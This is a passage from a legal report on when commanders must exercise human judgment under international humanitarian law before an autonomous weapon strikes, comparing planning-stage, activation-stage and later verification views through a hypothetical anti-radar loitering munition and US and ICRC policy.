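# Approving an autonomous weapon in advance: when human judgment must be exercised under international humanitarian law

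## The legal duties and the time between approval and strike

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, requires the people who plan an attack to check that the target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A pilot with a guided bomb makes those checks for a particular target. The commander or operator who approves the use of an autonomous weapon, called here the supervising person, has to make them before anyone can say which object the weapon will hit. The strike may come seconds or hours later, or many months later in the case of a mine. Lawyers and governments disagree about how early the supervising person can make the judgment, and about whether it still counts if conditions change before the strike.

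No treaty defines autonomous weapons in general, but the definitions in use are similar. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes three, from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE is the group of states that has drafted possible rules on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. All three definitions describe weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 also excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets" themselves. A munition that a crew sends into an area to look for radars is therefore an autonomous weapon, but a missile fired at a radar the crew has already located is not, however advanced its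 guidance.

An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, counts mines, some loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area before they strike) and the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles as autonomous weapons. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC sees armed forces moving away from these practices as they develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions and widen the range of targets.

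### How the weapon finds its target

The target profile connects the person's choice to the eventual strike. It is a stored description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. A profile might include the shape, heat pattern, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. When a sensor reading matches the profile closely enough, the weapon strikes.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition built to destroy air-defense radars, illustrates the sequence. According to the manufacturer, as cited by Sari, the crew programs a search area before launch but needs no prior intelligence about where a radar is. The munition carries a library of signatures from known hostile radars. It flies to the area, circles, and compares any radar emission it detects with the library. If the emission matches a signature, the munition dives at the source, but it aborts the attack if the radar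 stops emitting before impact.

People decide in advance the kind of target, the area, the period and how close a match is required. Conditions in the area then determine the specific target, place and time. If three radars of the right type stand in the area and only one switches on, the munition attacks that one, and nobody could have known at launch which one it would be. People can therefore decide to apply force "further in advance than with traditional weapons" (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2021), based on assumptions about the circumstances that will prevail later. The military benefits are faster reactions and a weapon that works without a communications link, but the user may not know the exact target, place or time.

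Profiles also differ in how closely they correspond to the legal category they represent. A weapon can detect a hostile air-defense radar by the same emission that makes the radar a threat. Sari contrasts this with a weapon modeled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition, which would classify vehicles by learned visual features. These features are only a proxy for military status, so a match is weaker evidence that the object is a lawful target.

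This report uses one hypothetical case from here on. A commander approves the use of an anti-radar loitering munition at 06:00. The crew launches it at 08:00, and it searches an area of 20 square kilometers for 2.5 hours. Its target profile contains the signature of one type of enemy air-defense radar. For simplicity, the crew activates the munition at launch and it starts searching immediately. A strike could therefore occur at any time from 08:00 to 10:30, which is 2 to 4.5 hours after the approval. The search time is a published figure for the Harpy, and the other details are invented.

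### Five moments for human judgment

The earliest moment for human judgment is the legal review of the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing the main rules on attacks, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers know the sensors, the profiles, the test results and the expected manner of use. They can learn how often the munition mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, but they cannot know whether a civilian airport will lie inside the 20 square kilometers. The ICRC adds that a state must repeat the review if the way the weapon selects or engages targets changes, for example through machine learning.

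Standing approval comes next, once a conflict is under way or expected. A commander gives it once for a class of future missions, often through rules of engagement, the instructions that set out when forces may act and against what. Such an instruction might permit anti-radar munitions against a listed radar type across a region for a month. Those who issue it know the enemy and its equipment, but not the date of any one mission, the search area, or which civilians will be nearby.

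Mission planning supplies much of that. It ends with mission approval, at 06:00 in the example. By then the planners have a map of the search area showing its houses, roads and hospitals, reports on the enemy units there, and some idea of how many civilians move through the area on an ordinary morning. They still don't know which radar will switch on, or whether its crew will have parked it beside a school.

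Activation, at 08:00, is the last step that requires a person. Staff can then compare the 06:00 picture with reports from the two hours since and hold the launch if something has changed. The object, time and exact place of the strike are still not fixed, but the weapon can strike only a matching emitter in the area before 10:30.

At the time of the strike, say 09:40, there is a specific radar in a specific place, with specific surroundings, and the munition has registered a signal match. The person supervising may know a good deal about this if the munition has a data link, but may otherwise know nothing until afterwards. The facts that bear most directly on whether the strike is lawful are therefore complete only when a person may no longer have any part in it.

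### What Article 57 requires, and of whom

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and sets more specific duties for attacks. Many of its rules also bind states outside the treaty as customary law.

Paragraph 2(a)(i) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change within hours. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which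 is a military objective only while that use lasts. An air-defense radar is military by nature, so its status is less likely to change.

Paragraph 2(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods (which weapon to use and how) to avoid, or at least minimize, incidental civilian harm. This duty applies to the decision whether to use an autonomous weapon at all. The ICRC argues that if another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm, the rules may require the attacker to choose it.

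Under the rule of proportionality in paragraph 2(a)(iii), attackers must refrain from deciding to launch an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, and the wording ties them to the decision to launch.

All three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria took the phrase to mean senior commanders only. Sari finds that state practice has since moved to a broader reading. The British military manual extends responsibility to anyone with any discretion over how the attack proceeds, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Under that test, the duties apply to the planners in the example and to the officer who approves the mission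 at 06:00. They apply to the launch crew at 08:00 only if the crew also has some discretion.

Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. Here the drafters did not specify who must act, so the duty can cover the people executing an attack as well as its planners. According to Sari, a 1973 ICRC commentary on the draft text explained that those who launch an attack needed separate treatment because the planners' observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly since. So the drafters expected time to pass between judgment and attack, and they added a further duty rather than limiting that time. How much this duty can achieve when nobody can reach the weapon is a separate question.

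The article also requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several military objectives would yield a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

### "Feasible", and the missing time limit

A precaution is feasible if an attacker can in practice take it, given "all circumstances ruling at the time", both humanitarian and military. This definition comes from later weapons treaties and from declarations that states made on joining the Protocol, not from Article 57 itself. The word "feasible" was a compromise. One version of the ICRC's draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, and Britain objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute obligation. Belgium described the resulting duty as one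 of means, not outcomes, so an attacker who did everything practicable and still hit the wrong object has not breached it.

Military considerations include the risk to troops gathering more information and the competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. Flying a drone over the search area at 07:55 could be feasible for one force but not for another. The word "feasible" appears in the clauses on verification and on means and methods, but not in those on proportionality and cancellation. The ICRC, drawing on its study of customary law, describes those last two duties as also requiring everything feasible.

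The Protocol gives no figure for how sure the attacker must be, and national manuals differ. As Sari reports, Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.

Article 57 also does not state how long before a strike a person may verify a target or weigh the civilian harm, or how long the result remains valid. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, ask how far in advance a person may make the assessment, when the user may assume that it remains valid after activation, and whether the law then requires an ongoing or new one. They also point out that the definition of feasibility does not settle the timing, because "at the time" could refer to the weapon's activation or to its arrival in the target area.

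The duties in Article 57(2) apply to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not specify when an attack begins or ends, and lawyers dispute whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon or only when the weapon selects a target.

### Where a person normally confirms the target

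Military procedure covers some of what the treaty leaves open. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, requires a legal assessment before any engagement and cautions that labeling something a target does not by itself make it lawful to engage. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves the rules of engagement and the sets of targets that forces may consider. Below that level, targeting follows one of two routes.

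Deliberate targeting handles targets that planners know about in advance, and it has six phases. In Sari's reconstruction, staff locate an object, describe its function and compile a file on it, and intelligence staff test whether the file is accurate and current. A validation review then considers whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether striking it would comply with the rules of engagement. After further planning, which includes a proportionality assessment, the joint force commander approves a prioritized list that goes to the units as an order. Validation can precede the strike by days, weeks or longer, and it concerns the object as the file describes it. Immediately before the engagement, the unit must therefore obtain positive identification, which means establishing with reasonable certainty, by sight, electronic sensors or other means, that the object it is about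 to hit is the validated target.

Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for that process. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, and a single team often carries them out in quick succession. At the "target" step, the person with engagement authority approves a strike on the specific object, after the legal checks and an estimate of collateral damage. Continuous tracking keeps the identification current until the weapon strikes.

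In both deliberate and dynamic targeting, a person normally connects the legal judgment to one particular object shortly before force reaches it. Nobody does so in the loitering munition example. Planners approve a type of radar in advance, much as in deliberate targeting, and the individual radar turns up during the mission, as in dynamic targeting. The signature match takes the place of positive identification, or serves as what Sari calls its analogue. The comparison has limits because doctrine is not law. Merel Ekelhof, whose work Sari cites, observes that a single intelligence source can sometimes satisfy the procedure for positive identification without establishing that the object is a lawful target. Still, the comparison shows that autonomy removes the human check on the individual object and leaves only the check on the category of target.

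### Four positions on timing

There are four competing views on when the supervising person must exercise judgment. Marco Sassòli and others hold that judgment during planning can be enough, provided the planners define the parameters of the attack and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. The ICRC holds that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it will be active. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue for human discretion over each attack as it happens, which would make weapons that select their own targets unlawful. Sari argues that the duty to verify targets continues after activation until the specific object has been identified, and that a machine may complete the verification.

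## The view that judgment during planning can be enough

The case for early judgment starts from the wording of Article 57. Its duties bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. On this view, a munition that matches a radar signal to its library only carries out a legal decision that someone made when choosing the signal, the area and the period. Planners, whom the article mentions first, work before an attack, and the article sets no time limit on their judgment.

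Commanders have also always ordered force before they knew all the facts. An officer who schedules an artillery barrage for dawn relies on a forecast of who will be in the target area when the shells land. The rule of proportionality also requires forecasts. If a forecast can be enough in principle, the question is how reliable it has to be. That depends on the target, the place and the available information, as well as the time between the order and the attack.

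People who judge at the last moment can also judge badly. In *A Reply to the Critics*, Schmitt (2013) gave two examples in response to a call by Human Rights Watch to ban these weapons. In 1988 the computers of the USS Vincennes correctly showed an aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and destroyed them. These cases show that people make serious mistakes under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that planners would do better, because planners working hours earlier would have had no aircraft to look at.

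### Setting the limits in advance

Sassòli accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they set its parameters and give the weapon the information it needs to apply them.

The requirement about information is the more demanding of the two. In the example of the anti-radar munition, the weapon can apply a rule about the type of radar because its sensor detects the radar's emissions. It can apply a rule against striking within 300 meters of a school only if the planners have loaded the location of every school. If its only sensor is a radar receiver, it cannot apply a rule against striking while civilians are gathered near the radar, so the planners would have to choose an area where such gatherings are very unlikely or use another weapon. Sassòli's condition therefore sets no fixed number of hours, and in practice the time limit depends on how quickly the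 relevant facts can change without the weapon being able to detect it.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, explain how a person could make the judgment beforehand. Both taught at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity. They did not expect machines to be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the foreseeable future, so people would do the weighing and turn the result into numbers. For example, a person could decide how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying a tank and program that amount as a ceiling. The weapon would estimate the harm from a possible attack and, if the estimate was above the ceiling, hold its fire or ask an operator. A similar threshold could limit how much doubt is acceptable about whether the object is military.

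If the manufacturer fixes the ceiling during development, it has to be very low. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. A commander who thinks even that is too much for the situation would not use the weapon. If the ceiling is adjustable, the commander can set it before launch or, with some weapons, change it remotely during the mission.

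This method works only for a weapon that can estimate civilian harm. The anti-radar munition cannot, so its planners would have to do all the weighing themselves, through their choice of area and time. The method is also difficult to apply because, as Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge, military advantage depends on context and generally has to be determined case by case. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far from the front. A low ceiling deals with much of this variation, but not with cases where destroying the tank would bring almost no advantage.

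Planners also have to take precautions beyond the weapon's settings. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, planners must send a drone before the launch if it could narrow down the location of enemy forces and sending it is feasible. Like the ICRC, Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the law can require a human-controlled weapon when it would cause less civilian harm, but only if using it would not lower the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk.

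Schmitt and Thurnher place the "decisive juncture" at the commander's order sending the weapon into battle. The legal question is then whether that order was reasonable, given what the weapon can assess, how accurately it does so and how quickly the surroundings change. The longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision generally becomes. They give the example of a weapon programmed from a study of civilians' daily movements in the area. The study may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. If the weapon will operate under water or under heavy jamming, commanders should assume that launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgment.

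Ekelhof argues, based on how armed forces work, that human control over force is spread across the targeting process and does not rest only with the person who releases the weapon. A pilot who drops a bomb on a set of coordinates may know less about the building there than the analysts who compiled the file on it. Anyone who looks for human judgment only at the moment of release will therefore miss most of it. But when the staff have examined only a type of radar and an area, they know less about what the weapon will hit, even if the process involves just as many people and steps.

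### United States policy

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. In 2012 it became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

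The directive's glossary does not define that phrase, but other provisions give some idea of its meaning. Before development starts, senior officials must confirm that the design allows for such judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Those words were not in the 2012 version of the passage, which Schmitt and Thurnher reproduce, so the 2023 text expressly includes planning among the stages at which people may exercise the judgment. Officials must also confirm that the weapon will complete its engagements within a period and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. This prevents an approval from running indefinitely, but the directive sets no maximum period.

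The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In 2021 an army colonel working on defenses against drones said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the remark and calls it simply wrong. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the policy, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

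The directive relies instead on senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Several categories are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The anti-radar munition, which hunts for targets in enemy territory, would need the review. The directive does not cover mines at all, though they can leave the longest gap between human judgment and explosion. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticizes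 this waiver and the ambiguity of key terms.

US policy doesn't treat approval of an autonomous weapon as approval of an attack. Senior review concerns the weapon, and a separate paragraph of the policy requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

US submissions to the GGE take a similar approach. The United States (2020) told the group that the most important issue is that people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". A 2024 US submission under a UN resolution repeated the point and opposed definitions based on levels of autonomy or technical criteria, which new technology could make obsolete. According to Sari, the US paper of September 2025, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats autonomous weapons as weapons systems that apply force. When a user relies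 on a weapon, the legal question is whether that reliance was reasonable in the circumstances. This is close to the test Schmitt and Thurnher propose, and it allows for judgment before the strike without specifying how long before.

The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update, asking what safeguards would apply if a revision reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment over force. Congress has meanwhile been considering its own rules. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early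 December there was no public sign of a new directive, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it.

### The cruise missile comparison

Long-range missiles are a precedent for a long gap between judgment and strike. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At subsonic speed, that flight takes more than two and a half hours, slightly longer than the munition in the example spends searching. In that time, soldiers could leave the target building, or civilians could arrive. The argument is that if a delay of that length does not in itself make a cruise missile attack unlawful, it should not make an autonomous weapon attack unlawful either.

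One objection is that a person has already chosen the missile's target, a difference Sari considers legally important. An operator who sends a weapon against a preselected target must verify that target before launch, but it is less clear when the duty to verify has to be met if the operator gives the weapon only a category of target. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank or a type of radar is too general.

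Supporters of early judgment can accept this difference and still defend the comparison. People can move toward or away from a chosen building while the missile is in flight, so the estimate of civilian harm can go out of date even though the target stays the same. The planners' information about the building can also go out of date, which is why military manuals include instructions to keep target lists current.

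The distinction between choosing an object and choosing a place is also not always sharp. The directive classifies some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch. Crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. The operator therefore relies on a prediction that no other suitable target will be in the seeker's view.

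Finally, if everything that could match the profile is a lawful target, choosing the category settles the status of each object in it. This works fairly well for enemy air-defense radars if their signature is distinctive, but badly for trucks, whose status depends on their current use.

Even for the radar, the reply is less convincing on proportionality. The planners of a missile strike can study the surroundings of one building. A circle with a radius of 100 meters around it covers about 0.03 square kilometers, whereas the munition's search area is 20 square kilometers, more than 600 times as large. Planners using the munition would have to know how many civilians might be near any point where a radar could stand, or choose an area so empty that the radar's exact position hardly matters. The comparison shows that a gap of several hours is not unlawful in itself, but not that a judgment about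 an area is as well informed as one about a building.

### How far back the argument reaches

If people may judge before the strike, they might do so weeks or years before. The earliest they could do so is during the legal review of the weapon, but Schmitt and Thurnher reject this option. Proportionality and precautions depend on the civilians and the military advantage in a particular situation, so reviewers generally cannot assess them. The one exception Schmitt and Thurnher allow is a weapon whose use would inevitably cause civilian harm of a predictable extent, such as malware developed for one attack. With any other weapon, the commander still has to decide whether its performance and built-in limits suit the place where it will be used.

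Rules of engagement alone cannot supply the judgment either. They often reflect policy and can be much stricter than the law, which is why Schmitt and Thurnher compare a weapon's programmed limits to them. Directive 3000.09 lists rules of engagement and the law of war as separate requirements. An attack can comply with the rules and still be unlawful, for example if they permit strikes on a listed type of radar and the enemy has parked one in a crowded hospital courtyard.

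A standing approval may involve more legal judgment than that. Before a commander authorizes strikes on one type of radar for a month, lawyers could establish that the munition rarely misidentifies other objects as that radar. But they could not know which civilians will be nearby or whether a less harmful weapon will be available on the 25th day. The advantage of destroying a radar may also have changed by then, because the air campaign it threatened could be over.

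No one who holds this view argues that a standing approval is enough by itself. Sassòli's condition applies to planners who set the parameters of an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher require a commander to decide in the "attendant circumstances" and for the particular battlespace. Ekelhof describes a process of many successive decisions, not a single authorization at the start. US policy requires everyone who authorizes or directs the use of the weapon to take care, even after the weapon has been approved.

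A standing approval comes closest to being enough when it covers only places where civilians are unlikely to be present. Schmitt argues that even a weapon that cannot tell civilian from military objects can be lawful in some places, such as a remote desert or a stretch of the high seas far from shipping routes. If a standing approval covered only such places, the officer approving each mission would have little left to assess. Someone would still have to check, for example, that no fishing fleet had entered the area that week. The check might take only a minute, but a standing approval cannot replace it because it depends on conditions at a particular place and time.

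Mission approval is the decision for which this view is defensible. At 06:00 in the example, the commander knows enough about the place and period to judge whether a strike anywhere in the search area before 10:30 would be lawful. Concluding that it would be lawful may well be reasonable if the area is sparsely populated and the radar type is distinctive, but probably isn't if the area contains a town.

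If the crew has no discretion before launch, the strike relies on the 06:00 judgment, which may be up to 4.5 hours old by then. If an officer checks that judgment against new reports at 08:00 and can hold the launch, the latest human judgment is at most 2.5 hours old at the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher do not separate approval from launch in this way, but their point about time favors the later check. The duty to cancel also continues after early approval. If the commander learns at 07:30 that displaced families have moved into the search area, the 06:00 approval no longer justifies the launch.

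## The view that every possible strike must be judged at activation

On the planning view, most of the legally required judgment can be made at the 06:00 approval, and a check at 08:00 adds safety. The ICRC says the judgment must be made at 08:00, when the crew activates the munition. It believes existing law already requires this, but it also proposes new treaty limits because it thinks users can make the judgment only under strict constraints. The ICRC first published this argument in October 2025, and a version dated December 2025 added an executive summary and editorial changes.

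### From human judgment to activation

The argument starts from the premise that IHL works only through people's decisions, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. A machine can do technical work, such as comparing a radar emission with a library of signatures, but a person must still decide whether the things that match are military objectives and whether the machine's processing is reliable enough for the attack to be lawful.

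If only people may judge, and an activated weapon can strike without further human action, a judgment postponed until after activation may never be made. The ICRC therefore holds that people must complete the judgment by the moment of activation.

Nobody knows when the weapon is activated which strike will occur, so the judgment has to cover every strike that could. The ICRC requires users to assess "any and all possible strikes" across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for every relevant and reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike.

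This is more demanding than judging the mission on average. Suppose 400 people live in a village covering one of the 20 square kilometers in the example, and nobody lives in the rest. The average is 20 people per square kilometer, so a planner relying on it would expect fewer than one person within 100 meters of a strike. A strike in the village would have about 13 people within that distance. The ICRC's approach requires the strike in the village to be lawful in its own right. Unless the commander can justify harm on that scale, the crew must redraw the search area or establish that no radar could stand in the village.

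The duty covers only what is "foreseeable", so it is not a guarantee. The supervising person has to allow for a market that opens beside the main road at 09:00 every Tuesday, but perhaps not for a sudden fire that drives people out of a nearby town. Yet the ICRC also writes that users must "ensure" that all possible strikes comply. Britain opposed that verb for target verification when states negotiated Article 57. If a user activates a weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger a strike, the ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack, meaning one liable to hit military objectives and civilians without distinction. On this view, a commander who has no information about the area may not launch, even if none was available.

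### Doubts about the premises

States disagree about whether only people may make the judgments IHL requires. In the GGE's debates, Boulanin and colleagues found that some states and experts believe the legal duties belong to human beings, who must make these judgments themselves. Others see IHL as mainly about effects, so a machine that reliably avoids unlawful harm could make at least some of the assessments. A middle group holds that people remain responsible but may rely on machines, and perhaps should, where doing so reduces harm.

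Drawing on later workshops, SIPRI (2023) reported that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions, within limits, to support, inform and implement aspects of the judgments on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC's allowance for technical tasks is compatible with that. The disagreement is about where a technical task ends and a legal judgment begins. Matching a radar signal is easy to classify as technical. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine a weapon that estimates how many civilians are near a tank and compares the number with a ceiling. That is closer to weighing proportionality, even though a person chose the ceiling.

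The GGE's agreed language does not settle the question either. In 2019 the GGE called human judgment "essential" to ensuring that any use of these weapons is lawful, and it adopted the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. Boulanin and colleagues point out that this principle concerns who is responsible and leaves open how far that person may rely on a machine's evaluation.

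The definition of an autonomous weapon also doesn't quite establish that every possible strike must be judged at activation. Such a weapon can strike without further human action, but a person may still be able to act, and operators supervise almost all current systems in real time. The definition means only that users cannot count on a later judgment. That is enough to support the ICRC's conclusion for a munition without a data link, but with a warship's defensive gun, an operator at the console can make some of the judgment after activation.

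### Why the weapon must be predictable and its targets objects

A person can assess every possible strike only if the range of possible strikes is small. The ICRC wants a treaty to keep that range small by banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest. It has called for binding rules since 2021, and on 18 November it again warned states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that they must act now to preserve human control over force.

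The ban on unpredictable weapons follows most directly from the argument, because users can't judge every possible strike without knowing what the weapon might do. They need to understand its sensors, its target profile and its likely errors in the conditions of use, including darkness, bad weather and enemy attempts to deceive it. The ICRC compares using a weapon without this understanding to blind firing. It has particular doubts about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation, and about swarms whose collective behavior users can describe only in probabilities.

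Having only probabilities for a weapon's effects should not rule it out. Gunners also know only statistically where their shells will land. The test should be whether anyone has measured the pattern in conditions like those of the attack, which is much harder for a swarm reacting to an enemy than for a shell. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further and argues that unpredictability does not make autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate, because the principle of distinction chiefly regulates how people use weapons. The ICRC partly agrees, since it distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate in all their normal uses from weapons that a commander uses indiscriminately on a particular occasion.

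The other proposed ban covers weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier who is a lawful target may be wounded or surrendering a few seconds later, and the law then protects that soldier from attack. No gesture of surrender has an agreed meaning. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Sensor data may also look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle with raised hands and one preparing to shoulder it.

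Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not. A user at 08:00 cannot settle such questions about people nobody has yet encountered, and the ICRC doubts that any target profile could settle them later. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines targeting people, regardless of when the judgment is made.

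### Military by nature or through use

The ICRC would permit strikes on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. A judgment made at 08:00 is still valid at 09:40 only if the object's legal status has probably stayed the same. An air-defense radar contributes to the enemy's military action all morning. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may become one because enemy forces are about to cross it. Once the troops leave or take another road, both are likely to be civilian objects again, but a sensor would detect no change in either one.

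Attacking an object because of its intended use is harder still, because the attacker has to work out what the enemy plans to do. The signs of that intent vary too much for a stored profile to contain them all. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian.

Objects that are military by nature are also usually easier to recognize. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine type, and is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship, with one that searches for utility trucks converted for soldiers. Civilians could be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. The states and experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted similarly expected the law to allow more reliance on technical indicators for a military base than for a school temporarily used as a headquarters.

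Even when an object belongs to the category, destroying it must still offer a definite military advantage at the time. If friendly troops capture a radar at 09:00 and switch it on, its signal still matches the profile. The ICRC accepts that people can classify such objects in advance only "to some extent". A commander would have to keep the search area away from places that friendly forces might reach before 10:30.

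### Limits on time, place and number

The ICRC also wants to limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike, though it does not propose figures. A longer operation or a larger area allows more changes that could invalidate the judgment made at activation, and each additional strike has its own possible consequences. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that isn't feasible, it wants the weapon to have a mechanism that makes it destroy or neutralize itself.

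The most restrictive proposal would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. The supervising person would then have almost no civilian harm to weigh, wherever and whenever the strike occurred. In a city, that person would have to consider people near every possible target and the indirect effects of damage to water or electricity supplies. The ICRC counts these indirect effects however distant or delayed they are, as long as they are reasonably foreseeable.

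This proposal goes beyond what the duty to judge strictly implies. Existing law permits an attack that will probably harm civilians, provided the harm is not excessive, and a commander with good information could sometimes conclude that no possible strike in a thinly populated area would cause excessive harm. Excluding civilians altogether is a choice to leave a margin for error. The ICRC presents its limits as additions that build on existing law, and acknowledges that states disagree about which limits the law already contains.

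### Why instructions given in advance are not enough

The ICRC says instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", citing the continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. At first this seems to conflict with its claim that the judgment must be complete at activation, because an autonomous weapon's settings are themselves instructions issued in advance.

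Attackers must gather and analyze information right up to the launch. The 06:00 approval in the example is an advance instruction. If nobody reads the reports that arrive over the next two hours, the crew activates the munition at 08:00 on a judgment made at 06:00, and the ICRC's requirement is not met. A standing approval from the previous month falls even further short of it. Built-in safeguards, such as a timer that disarms the weapon, do not satisfy the duty by themselves, although they may be a reason to choose one weapon over another.

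The duty to gather information also continues during the attack, as far as is feasible. If a report at 09:00 shows families moving into the search area and the munition has a data link, the commander must cancel the attack. That requires a new legal assessment after activation, which seems to conflict with the ICRC's statement that such assessments can only come before it. The two claims are consistent if the judgment at activation is a minimum requirement. The supervising person must then be able to justify every possible strike without relying on a later intervention, and must still intervene if that becomes necessary and feasible. Sari criticizes the ICRC's account and holds that target verification continues after activation.

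### When the attack begins

The argument depends on when an attack begins, which Article 49 does not specify. If an attack with the munition begins only when it selects a radar at 09:40, the launch at 08:00 is part of the preparations. In 2019 the United States told the GGE that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack, and that firing it once might be only part of an attack.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest dating an attack from the moment it directly endangers a person or object. With an autonomous weapon, at least three moments could qualify. The table shows them for the example, using an invented sequence in which the munition detects an emission at 09:38 and confirms a match at 09:40.

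| Attack begins at | Time in the example | What the supervising person must have done by 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 08:00 | Completed the legal assessment of every possible strike until 10:30, using reports received up to the launch |
| Identification of a possible target | 09:38 | Planned the attack on a reasonable forecast, and provided for any check that the law requires at 09:38 |
| Selection of the target for force | 09:40 | Planned the attack on a reasonable forecast, and provided for any check that the law requires in the seconds before the dive |

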